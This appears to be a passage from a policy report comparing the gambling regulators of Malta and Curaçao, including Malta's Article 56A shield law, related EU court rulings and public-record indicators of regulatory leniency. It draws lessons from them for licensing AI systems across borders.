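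Malta's complaint about the players also has some merit. Malta says they used a service that worked as promised and called it illegal only after they lost. A gambler who can keep every win and reclaim every loss takes no financial risk. Peter Agius, a Maltese member of the European Parliament from the Nationalist Party, asked his government to bring the law into line with EU rules, but also asked the Commission to act on the funding of doubtful claims.

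Emiliou replies that Malta chose the wrong remedy. If an Austrian court misapplies EU law, the company should appeal in Austria, where judges can refer questions to the EU court. Once the judgment is final, a Maltese court may refuse it only in an extreme case, such as when it gives effect to open discrimination by nationality. Emiliou concedes that some refund judgments may rest on doubtful gambling laws. But a Maltese judge would have to establish that case by case, whereas Article 56A settles it in advance for all such judgments. If Malta thinks that Austria's gambling law breaks EU law, it can take Austria to the EU court itself.

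He also rejects the idea that a Maltese licence gives its holder the right to serve the whole Union. Member states don't have to recognise one another's gambling licences or rely on checks by a regulator they don't control. Since the licence gives no such right, recognising an Austrian judgment can't take it away, which undermines both Simiana's reasoning and the government's.

### What the EU court decided in 2026

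The European Commission opened a case against Malta on 18 June 2025. According to its *June infringements package* (2025), Malta was making its courts "systematically refuse" other countries' judgments and was discouraging people from suing its licensees in Malta. The government had two months to answer and promised to do so. If the Commission finds the answer inadequate, it can issue a formal opinion and then take Malta to court. *CJEU declines to rule on Malta's Bill 55 shield law* (Halvorsen, 2026) still described the case as open on 22 November 2026.

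The EU court decided several related disputes, mostly in the players' favour. EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Procedure Against Malta* (2025) describes the Wunner case, in which an Austrian player sued the managing directors of a Maltese casino personally for his losses. The court ruled early in 2026 that such a player could rely on the law of his own country. A lawyer quoted in iGamingCapital.mt's *Gaming experts shrug off European ruling's impact on Malta's Art. 56A* pointed out that Article 56A matters only when someone tries to enforce a judgment in Malta. It therefore does not protect property a director owns in another country.

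The Lottoland case, decided on 16 April, dealt directly with the freedom to provide services. A customer in Germany had lost money on slot machines and lottery bets with two Maltese companies between June 2019 and July 2021. The customer transferred the claim to another company, which sued in Malta, and the Maltese court asked the EU court for guidance. FFF Legal's *CJEU Rules Member States Can Restrict Cross-Border Online Gambling* (2026) reports the EU court's answer that Germany could ban games that Malta had licensed, German law could treat the contracts as void, and the player could reclaim the stakes. The court also found that Germany's later switch to licensing didn't legalise what companies had sold before, and that playing on a Maltese site and then suing was not in itself an abuse of rights.

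On 21 May the court ruled on orders that freeze a debtor's bank accounts in other member states. According to Degiorgio's *Maltese legislation prohibiting the enforcement of foreign judgments is a relevant factor*, judges may take Article 56A into account when they decide whether such an order is urgent. The article was meant to protect Maltese licensees, but it may now make it easier to freeze their money in other member states. iGamingCapital.mt's *CJEU ruling could make it easier for EU players* notes that the court did not declare the article invalid.

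Only one case before the EU court that year directly raised the question of whether Article 56A was lawful. In 2023, Spielerschutz Sigma, an Austrian litigation funder, had asked a law firm whether the new article would stop it from collecting refunds. The firm, which charged €5,000 according to the Maltese newspaper Illum (2026), replied that Maltese courts could not conceivably apply the article. A Maltese court applied it less than four weeks later, and the funder sued the firm. The Viennese court hearing the case asked the EU court whether the Maltese law was compatible with Brussels I bis.

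On 23 April 2026 Advocate General Emiliou advised the court not to answer, because the Viennese judge had to decide whether the lawyers had been careful, which didn't depend on whether they were right. In case the court disagreed, he added that Article 56A was "manifestly incompatible" with the regulation.

The court followed the first piece of advice on 19 November, so it did not address the second. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Urteil des Gerichtshofs in der Rechtssache C-683/24* (2026) explains that under Austrian law an expert isn't liable for an opinion that was reasonably defensible when given, so the dispute could be settled without a ruling on the Maltese law. Goldsmith's *Bill 55 debate continues after ECJ sidesteps EU law question* (2026) cites an Austrian lawyer who mentioned rumours that the parties had made up the case to get a ruling, although Emiliou had found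 no clear sign of this.

Emiliou's view isn't binding, and the court neither approved nor condemned Article 56A. But the Lottoland judgment rejected the broad reading of the freedom to provide services that the article relies on, so Malta would probably lose if the Commission took it to court. Until then, Maltese judges can go on refusing to enforce foreign judgments against gambling companies licensed in Malta.

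### Austria's way round the Maltese courts

Austria's government has proposed a way to make companies pay refunds without Malta's help. Its bill would replace the single online licence with licences for several companies, but only companies that have paid their tax debts and complied with every final refund judgment could get one. According to APA-OTS's *Glücksspielgesetz-Novelle passiert Finanzausschuss* (2026), companies that now operate without an Austrian licence would also have to stop by the end of 2026. The new licences would be valid from 1 October 2027, so these companies would lose nine months of business. In the headline of Hodoschek (2026), *Online-Monopol fällt, Entschädigungen für 20.000 Spieler, schwarze Listen*, the number of players due compensation is 20,000.

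The bill also provides for blocking websites and payments, and allows officials to place undercover test bets. Illum reports a 45% tax on gross gambling revenue, a €370,000 licence fee and a minimum share capital of €3 million.

These measures depend on each other, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a company would make €10 million a year in Austria with a licence, and €16 million without one because it would pay no Austrian gambling tax. It owes €25 million in refunds and back taxes. Over five years, with nine months lost, the licence would bring in €42.5 million, or €17.5 million after the debts. Staying illegal would bring in €80 million. Blocking would have to cut that by about 78% to make the licence the better choice. For a company with no debts, a 47% cut would be enough. The companies that owe players the most are therefore the least likely to apply for a licence, unless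 the blocks work very well.

The Freedom Party objects that the bill would license companies that have been breaking the law, while the Greens say it favours gambling companies and is mainly about revenue. The finance minister, Markus Marterbauer, answers that the state can control these companies better once they are legal.

Malta delayed Austria's vote on its new gambling bill. EU countries must show one another certain draft laws before passing them, and Austria sent the bill to Brussels on 4 August 2026, which started a three-month wait (APA-OTS, *Finanzministerium setzt nächsten Schritt zu neuem Glücksspielgesetz*, 2026). Malta's formal objection extended the wait to 7 December (Tupikova, *Malta Opinion Delays Austria Gambling Law Into December*, 2026). The bill was the first item on the lower house's agenda for 9 December (Tupikova, *Austria Gambling Reform Bill Tops National Council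 Agenda 9 Dec*, 2026).

### Protection from parliament

Malta could have protected its licensees in this way even with a perfect gambling regulator. Even if the MGA vetted every owner and tested every game, a Maltese court would still refuse to enforce an Austrian customer's valid judgment. Rules that protect a regulator from ministers don't limit parliament's right to change the law, and a judge can apply the new law without being biased.

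The government told the EU court that gambling was "essential" to the economy, accounting for about 7% of output and 5.2% of jobs in 2023. Emiliou concluded that, despite its constitutional language, Article 56A was meant to shield the industry. This doesn't prove capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense, because a government that depends so heavily on an industry might protect it without any lobbying.

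A self-interested state ignores H, the harm its licensees do abroad, when it decides whom to license. Refund judgments make licensees pay for part of that harm. By blocking these judgments, Malta's article moved the cost back to the players and made a Maltese licence more valuable to companies that sell where they lack local permission. Anyone assessing a hub should therefore check whether its courts enforce foreign judgments against licensees, even if its regulator looks good.

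### How the EU reaches AI companies abroad

The EU's AI Act avoids much of the argument over whose licence counts, because it applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is. It also applies if only the system's output is used in the EU. For example, it covers a company outside the EU that ranks job applicants for a Dutch employer and sends back only the ranking.

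Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before they sell a high-risk system there, and importers must check that the provider did the required assessment. These duties, which mostly start in December 2027, give the authorities someone in the EU to question or fine. A licence from a hub outside the EU would not replace any of them. The Act does allow the EU to accept assessments by bodies in countries with which it has an agreement, but those bodies must meet the EU's requirements.

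Customers' countries have already shut out AI services. At the end of March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company closed ChatGPT to people in Italy for about four weeks while it added privacy information and age checks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) reports that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, and that use of tools for getting round blocks rose. The ban made OpenAI change its service but kept determined users out only briefly.

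In January 2025 the same authority ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose app had just disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. South Korea had new downloads suspended in February and allowed them again in April. The table, inferred partly from these cases and partly from gambling, shows the main routes by which a foreign AI system reaches people.

| Route | What the host state can do | How people get round it |
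|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Order app stores to remove it | Use the website or a foreign store account |
| Website | Order internet providers to block it | Use software that hides their location |
| Cloud service for businesses | Order the cloud company to stop supplying local customers | Buy through a company abroad |
| Paid subscription | Order banks and card companies to refuse payments | Use a free version or cryptocurrency |
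| Part of another product | Ban the product or fine its seller | Import it privately |
| Downloaded model | Act against organisations that use it | Run it on their own computers |

An AI company is in one respect easier to block than a casino, because its most valuable customers are often businesses, which won't hide their location or pay in cryptocurrency to use a banned hiring tool. But blocking a service that businesses rely on would cost the host state more, and a government may hesitate to do it.

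### Models that anyone can download

DeepSeek had also published its model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. Within days Microsoft was offering the model from its own cloud, so blocking DeepSeek's app didn't stop anyone from using the model elsewhere. A model with 70 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up 35 gigabytes. That fits on an ordinary laptop's disk, though running the model well takes a more powerful machine. Once thousands of people have copies, they don't need an app, account or payment that a state could block, and the state that licensed the model can't recall the copies.

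A country can still act against organisations within its borders that use downloaded models. Banks and hospitals are easy to find and have a lot to lose, but a fraudster running the same model at home would be hard to trace. The AI Act exempts many freely licensed models from some paperwork, but a high-risk system built on one has to meet the full requirements. A Dutch employer who screened applicants with such a system would have legal duties that the authorities could enforce.

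A licensing authority should treat permission to release a model's weights as a separate and more serious decision than permission to offer the model as a service. The authority can stop a service that turns out to be dangerous, but once the weights are out, it and every host state have lost most of their tools for controlling the model.

### Suing an AI company in another country

People harmed by a foreign AI system could face the same problem as the Austrian gamblers. A hub could pass its own version of Article 56A for AI companies, and if the hub were outside the EU, Brussels I bis wouldn't require its courts to enforce European judgments.

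The EU's new product liability rules may let some injured people get compensation without having to enforce a judgment abroad. The rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, an injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. But the rules cover only injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so they don't help someone whom a hiring system wrongly rejected. The Commission has also dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI under national law.

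For other kinds of harm, a host state could copy the idea behind Austria's bill and refuse access to any provider that hadn't paid earlier judgments. It could also require a deposit or insurance policy within its borders, so that victims could collect without going through the hub's courts. The amount would have to rise with the number of people affected, or a large provider would treat it as a small fee. Even a modest deposit would be harder for start-ups to afford than for large developers.

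### One AI licence or one for each country

Separate licences give each country control but multiply the cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI licence costs a company €200,000 in tests and legal work, and that the product earns €50,000 per million inhabitants while the licence lasts. Licences in all 27 EU countries would cost €5.4 million, compared with €200,000 for one licence that every country recognised. A large developer could pay either amount. A small company would have to choose its markets, and no company would make money in the eight EU countries with fewer than four million people, which include Malta.

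If companies stayed away from those countries, people there would avoid the bad products but also miss the good ones. Companies do stay away from difficult markets, even large ones. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its next models for images and text from the EU, which has about 450 million people, because of uncertainty about the rules.

Losing recognition is also expensive. When an agreement between Switzerland and the EU on medical devices lapsed in May 2021, Swiss manufacturers had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel their products. Their trade association estimated the cost at 114 million francs initially and 75 million a year after that.

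Mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's licences, would help small companies and small markets most. A small country could rely on tests that it couldn't afford to run itself. But its residents would then be only as safe as the most lenient regulator in the arrangement allows, and the companies with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to apply to that regulator.

Britain now relies on foreign regulators' decisions about medicines, roughly as it once did for gambling. Since January 2024, its medicines regulator has had a faster procedure for drugs approved by trusted foreign regulators, including those of the United States, the EU and Japan. The British regulator still examines each application and can refuse it. Trusting these regulators is more reasonable than trusting Alderney was, because the American regulator, for example, approves drugs mainly for Americans,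 while Alderney licensed casinos mainly for people who lived elsewhere.

A host state could apply the same test to AI. It might accept another country's approval of a hiring tool if thousands of employers there used it, since a bad decision by the regulator would harm that country's own job applicants. It should be more wary of a licence for a product that hardly anyone in the issuing state uses. An international certificate for the issuing state's regulator would give some further assurance.

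Countries could also share evidence but make their own decisions. Under Project Orbis, the United States and several other countries have reviewed applications for the same cancer drugs at the same time since 2019, and each still decides for itself. If €170,000 of the hypothetical €200,000 licence cost went on tests that every regulator accepted, each additional country would cost €30,000. It would then be worth entering any market with more than 600,000 people, which is every EU country except Malta. All 27 licences would cost €980,000, nearly five times the price of one recognised licence, but each regulator could refuse to license a product in its own country.

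If a host state does recognise a foreign AI licence, it should keep the right to suspend a product immediately and require the licensee to accept the jurisdiction of its courts. It should also require the issuing state to enforce foreign judgments against licensees, and end recognition automatically if that state passes a law like Article 56A. Malta's licensees kept their access to willing host states after 2023 because no such condition existed.

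## Checking a regulator from its public record

A host state deciding whether to trust a foreign licence usually can't read the licensing files, though it can calculate a few figures from registers and annual reports. These figures may suggest that a regulator is lenient, but they can't establish capture in the strict sense, which also requires evidence that the industry caused the leniency.

### Seven indicators

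| Indicator | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applications refused | Refusals divided by all applications decided | Weak applicants may stay away or withdraw |
| Time to decision | Median days from complete application to decision | A quick decision may be efficient or careless |
| Inspections per licensee | Inspections in a year divided by licensees of the same type | A ten-minute visit counts as much as a full audit |
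| Licensees per member of staff | Licensees divided by employees | Contractors don't appear, and staff may have other duties |
| Share of revocations begun by the regulator | Its own revocations divided by all revocations and surrenders | A company may surrender its licence to avoid losing it |
| Fines as a share of licensees' revenue | A year's fines divided by the same year's revenue | Low fines may mean good behaviour, and one big case can dominate |
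| Penalties before or after foreign action | Days between the first foreign charge, fine or judgment and the home regulator's first step | Foreign police may have powers that the regulator lacks |

The refusal rate is the easiest figure to misread. Suppose 100 companies are thinking of applying to a hub and 40 of them are unfit. If the regulator is strict, most unfit companies expect to fail, so only five apply, along with the 60 fit ones. The regulator refuses four of the five and licenses one by mistake, a refusal rate of about 6%. If the regulator is lenient, all 100 apply. It refuses ten of the unfit companies and licenses the other 30, a refusal rate of 10%. The lenient regulator has the higher refusal rate even though it licensed 30 times as many unfit companies.

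Whether a slow decision is a good sign depends on whether the applicant may trade in the meantime. Delay costs a new applicant in Malta money because it can't trade until it has a licence, but delay suited the hundreds of companies in Curaçao that traded on provisional licences while they waited. If a regulator doesn't publish its waiting times, an outsider can estimate the average wait by dividing the usual number of pending applications by the number decided each year. With 15 pending and 30 decided a year, the average wait is six months. Malta's table of applications includes the decisions but not the number pending.

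### Malta in 2024 and 2025

The Malta Gaming Authority (MGA) closed 30 applications for new licences in 2025. It issued 19 licences, and its Supervisory Council, the internal body that reviews applications, formally rejected two applications. Companies withdrew or the authority cancelled the other nine. The refusal rate is therefore 7% counting only formal rejections, or 37% counting all 11 failed applications. For 2024 the two rates are 5% and 54%.

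Part of the gap probably comes from "Minded Letters", which warn applicants that the authority intends to refuse their application. The applicant then has 20 days to withdraw or argue its case. This is fair to applicants, but it also lets a company avoid a formal refusal that other regulators might ask about. Publishing the number of withdrawals that follow a letter would show how many refusals the authority had been ready to make.

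The authority's inspection total is a poor measure of how closely it supervises online companies. It carried out 7,903 inspections in 2025, or 26 for each licensed company, but all of them were at physical premises in Malta. Of these, 6,165 were at the country's four casinos, or about four visits per casino per day.

For online companies, the nearest equivalent is a full compliance audit. Outside firms approved by the authority completed 15 in 2025 and 13 in 2024, according to the Malta Gaming Authority's *The MGA publishes its 2024 Annual Report and Financial Statements*. Even if all 15 concerned online licences, auditing all 302 online licences once at that rate would take about 20 years, and a licence lasts ten. The authority also did 109 narrower reviews, 49 of them about betting on Maltese football.

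The authority started 43 examinations of licensees' defences against money laundering in 2024 and 21 in 2025. It says the later ones were broader and took more resources. If so, each should have uncovered more, and outsiders could check this if the authority published the number of serious findings per examination.

The authority imposed 30 fines worth €162,520 in 2025, compared with 25 worth €306,250 in 2024. (The total in the 2025 accounts is €203,270, apparently because it covers penalties that became due during the year.) Licensees' total revenue is not published, so the comparison here uses the industry's value added. It grew by 3.5% in 2025, according to SBC News (2026), so fines fell from about €223 to €114 per million euros of value added. They would be a smaller share of revenue, which is larger than value added. Small fines may partly reflect regulatory practice in Malta, since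 the country's financial regulator, the MFSA, imposed only €570,673 across its whole sector in 2025.

Malta's regulator cancelled two licences in 2025 while companies surrendered 28, so cancellations made up 7% of the combined total. In 2024 they made up 29%, with eight cancellations and 20 surrenders. The regulator used to cancel more licences, with 14 cancellations in 2019 (SoloAzar, *The MGA Publishes its 2019 Annual Report and Financial Statements*, 2020) and 12 in 2020 (SoloAzar, *The MGA publishes its 2020 Annual Report and Financial Statements*).

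The notices in the Malta Gaming Authority's *Enforcement Register* show that the regulator gave up little by cancelling some licences. It suspended Oddsfly's licence in August 2018 and moved to cancel it only in May 2025, because the company owed €104,815 in fees. Goldwin had been suspended for almost six months when it lost its licence. Of the 11 cancellation notices in the register between November 2023 and mid-2025, eight cite money owed to the authority.

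The number of licences a regulator revokes is weak evidence of its independence unless we also know how much income it gave up. An authority that loses €500,000 a year by revoking one licence has shown more independence than one that revokes the licences of ten insolvent companies. The register would be much more useful if it listed the fees each company paid in the year before the regulator first acted against it.

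The Maltese notices don't include whether a foreign authority acted first, so an outsider has to match companies and dates by hand. But a table in the annual report shows that foreign regulators notified the MGA of illegal conduct 19 times between 2023 and 2025, while the MGA sent them no such notices. It does share information in other ways, including reports of suspicious bets that contributed to 66 investigations in 2025. Still, it supervises hundreds of companies whose customers mostly live abroad, so three years without sending a notice is surprising. The same table lists a total of 42 requests sent abroad by the MGA in 2024, but the rows add up to 30, so the sums are worth checking.

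### Curaçao's two registers

Curaçao records licence revocations in two registers. The main licence register of 21 September 2026 lists 50, all at the operator's request. The enforcement register of 14 September lists 31 revocations by the regulator and one licence that it declined to extend. The gambling site Casino Aurum made these counts, which Curaçao Chronicle reported in *CGA Records Operator-Requested and Regulatory Revocations in Separate Gaming Registers*.

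Together, the registers show that the regulator began 31 of 81 revocations (38%), or 32 of 82 (39%) if the refusal to extend is included. Someone who read only the main register would conclude that the regulator had never revoked a licence on its own initiative.

The true share could be higher, because some of the 50 companies may have left to avoid enforcement. The Curaçao Gaming Authority's *Instructions on wind-down of operations and discontinuation of online interfaces* (2026) requires a company surrendering its licence to tell the regulator why. If those explanations showed that half the 50 had expected to lose their licences, the regulator would have caused 56 of the 81 departures, or 69%. The share could also be lower, because some of the 31 may have been defunct companies like Oddsfly.

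Ten of the 32 enforcement actions are dated 25 November 2025, which suggests that the regulator cleared them as a batch. The pace then seems to have slowed. GICNT's *Curacao After the LOK Reform* reports 31 entries in the register of 10 July 2026, only one fewer than in the September version. GICNT is a private certifier of uncertain standing, but anyone with the two files can check the count.

GICNT also found that some companies were still under assessment in August 2026, more than nine months after their provisional licences had expired. That is a poor result for time to decision, probably due partly to staffing. The regulator supervises 617 licences with fewer than 30 staff, not counting contractors, according to Menary and Kunti's sources. That is more than 20 licences per employee, or about 15 using the higher published count of about 40 staff, compared with fewer than two in Malta.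 Malta's staff also inspect casinos and charity bingo, so they have less time for online companies than the ratio suggests, but that would hardly close the gap.

An outsider can't calculate Curaçao's fines as a share of gaming revenue. The enforcement register covers only measures that affect a licence's status, so it leaves out fines. The island also doesn't tax gaming revenue, so the state has one less reason to collect figures on it.

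The registers also change. In September 2025 the companies behind the crypto casino BC.Game and the large casino group Rabidi disappeared from the public list of revoked licences (Curaçao Chronicle, *Curaçao Gaming Authority Removes Revoked Operators from Public Register Amid BC.Game Controversy*, 2025). Both were in the version dated 13 September, according to the same outlet's *Curaçao Regulator Confirms BC.Game and Rabidi Still Listed as Revoked*. Industry sites had meanwhile speculated about a comeback. The Curaçao Gaming Authority's *License register* carries a warning that the lists don't guarantee that a licence is valid. Anyone relying on them should save dated copies.

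| Indicator | Malta 2024 | Malta 2025 | Curaçao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications formally refused | 5% | 7% | 19% (to December 2025) |
| Full audits per 100 online licences | 4 | 5 | Unknown |
| Licences per employee | 1.7 | 1.7 | More than 20 (15 on the higher staff count) |
| Revocations and surrenders begun by the regulator | 29% | 7% | 38% (to September 2026) |
| Fines per €1 million of value added | €223 | €114 | Unknown |
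| Notices of illegal conduct sent abroad | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

Curaçao's regulator looks stricter than Malta's on refusals and revocations, but it had more companies to remove because it had taken over hundreds that nobody had vetted properly. The Casino Secrets files also showed that it licensed companies whose owners it had doubts about. Comparing a regulator with its own earlier record is safer than comparing it with one that supervises different companies. Malta's cancellations, fines and examinations have fallen compared with its own earlier record, and that needs explaining. The industry may have become cleaner, but an increase of two audits a year is too small to show that.

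### What published figures leave out

Statistics don't show a minister's phone call, a question an assessor dropped, or a small company that lost its licence for something a large one got away with. Test applications and mutual evaluations can reveal some of this. For the rest, outsiders depend on auditors, whistleblowers and the press.

A clean audit covers only a regulator's accounts, though readers can easily mistake it for approval of the regulator's work. Grant Thornton found that the Malta Gaming Authority's accounts for 2025 gave a true and fair view of its finances. As is normal in such audits, it gave no opinion on how well the authority's internal controls worked, and it didn't examine whether the right companies had licences. A public audit office could check the licensing decisions by reading a sample of files.

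Organisations that should hear from licensees can also check a regulator's claims. Curaçao's law requires gambling companies to report suspicious betting. The Group of Copenhagen, an international network against match-fixing, told Menary and Kunti that it had never received an alert from a Curaçao-licensed operator. Maltese licensees filed 280 suspicious betting reports with their regulator in 2025.

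Complaints are harder to compare. Casino Guru received 2,316 complaints about Curaçao-licensed casinos in a year, or fewer than four per licence, while Malta's regulator received 3,643 requests for help from players, about 12 per licence. The higher Maltese figure doesn't mean that Maltese casinos treat players worse, because it counts requests to an official body, while the Curaçao figure counts complaints to a private website that many players have never heard of.

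Whistleblowers can explain how a regulator handled a case, but on a small island they are easy to identify. Luigi Faneyte, the investigator who filed the criminal complaint about Curaçao's licensing, also opened a website for reports about licensees. He closed the site because it received more complaints than he could handle, from at least nine countries. He told Menary and Kunti that the authorities had never replied to his own complaint. A trust company executive had also brought a case against him over his allegations, and he was due in court in Malta in October 2026.

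Journalists can follow up such allegations, though regulators don't always make it easy. Staff at the Curaçao regulator's office told Menary and Kunti that nobody was available to answer questions then or at any other time. The reporters emailed twenty questions, and nearly a month later the Curaçao Gaming Authority replied that it supervises companies according to risk, as regulators elsewhere do. That is a sensible policy, but outsiders can't tell whether the regulator follows it unless it publishes how many companies it considers high-risk and how often it inspects them.

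The press makes mistakes too. Menary and Kunti's publication listed nine main corrections after one of the people it had named sent a detailed response. In one case, it had cited an official evaluation as evidence about the new gambling law, but the evaluators had visited before the law took effect. News reports are more reliable when readers can check them against the regulator's documents.

### The Berlin ruling

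The Malta Gaming Authority went to court in Berlin to restrict what Lilith Wittmann, a German IT security researcher, could do with its documents. She had passed some of them to journalists and investigators, and in March 2026 she wrote on LinkedIn that the authority had created structures that enabled organised crime. The authority at first obtained a broad injunction against her. After a public hearing, the regional court Landgericht Berlin II upheld part of it and lifted the rest on 24 September (Menhard, 2026, *Gerichtsurteil stärkt Meinungs- und Pressefreiheit*).

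The court upheld the ban on Wittmann accessing the authority's portal again. It lifted the bans on her giving the documents to the press and investigators, and on her statements about organised crime. It treated those statements as opinions she was entitled to express, and didn't decide whether the authority had helped criminals.

The authority had argued that a ban on unauthorised access should also cover passing on the documents. The court disagreed, because giving someone a document is different from giving them access to a computer system. A regulator can therefore protect its systems without also stopping people from reporting what its files contain. If the court had agreed with the authority, any regulator whose files leaked could have used the breach to keep its own conduct out of the news.

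The documents included accounts of a Maltese company in the Lottoland group, which takes bets on lottery results. Wittmann used these to estimate that the group's practices had cost Germany about €400 million in tax between 2019 and 2023. No court has ruled on this claim, and it is unclear what the authority knew. Thomas Dünchheim, a specialist in gambling law, said German investigators had lacked evidence of how much the group earned in Germany. When asked about the case, the authority said German tax was a matter for the German authorities. That may be right, but its portal held figures the German authorities needed.

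The ruling doesn't make unauthorised access lawful or settle Wittmann's dispute with Curaçao's regulator. Curaçao Chronicle's *German Court Sides With Hacker Lilith Wittmann* reports that the regulator is considering legal action against her, and a German judgment gives limited protection to someone facing a case in a hub's own courts. Outsiders would depend less on leaks if the regulator published more.

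### What an AI authority should publish from its first day

An AI licensing authority could avoid many of these gaps by publishing the records listed below from the start, when it has no licensees to object. Later trends are also hard to interpret without figures for the first years. The list is an inference from the gambling registers.

| What to publish | What outsiders could then check |
|---|---|
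| Every application, with dates and outcome, including withdrawals after a warning of refusal | The real refusal rate and waiting times |
| Every licence, with the owner, system version, permitted uses and any question still open at approval | Whether the authority approves first and asks later |
| Every licence that ended, with who began the process, why, and the fees paid in the year before | Whether it acts against companies it can't easily afford to lose |
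| Every audit and inspection, with its type, who did it and the number of serious findings | Whether supervision is thorough or only frequent |
| Every fine, with the company's revenue | Whether large companies get off lightly |
| The dates of incident reports and foreign warnings, and of the authority's response | Whether it acts before or after others |
| Staff and contractors, the fee share of the five largest licensees, and ministers' instructions | Whether it has the means and freedom to act |

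The authority should publish the data in a machine-readable format and keep every old version online. Some details need protection, such as an unfixed security flaw or a whistleblower's name. When a report contains such details, the authority can publish its date and type immediately and add the details later.

Percentages will be of little use if the authority has few licensees. An authority that refused a fifth of applicants on average would still approve five in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵, or 33%). A hub that licensed only the most capable models would have few licensees, so it would need to publish its reasons for each decision.

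California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymized yearly summary, but even a careful reader may be unable to tell from it whether one company had all the incidents or how quickly officials responded.

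Incident reports also depend on a company recognising a problem and admitting it. SB 53 therefore bans retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. But these protections don't cover everyone who might notice a problem, or disclosures to the press. An AI authority's staff would need similar protection, since they are the most likely to know that the authority has approved a system over their objections.

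The independent audits that Illinois requires from 2028 can find a weakness even in a year with no accident and no whistleblower. Every developer covered will have one annually, whereas Malta completes about five full audits a year for every 100 online licences. The audits' usefulness will depend largely on who chooses and pays the auditors and how much they can see. An auditor who reads only a company's written procedures could miss a problem that an engineer would have reported.

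The two states' methods would work best together, because each produces dated evidence that can reveal gaps in the others. Suppose an auditor finds a serious fault in March, an employee reports the same fault in May, and the company files an incident report in September. If an AI authority published those dates but did nothing until October, anyone could see that it had waited seven months after the first warning.
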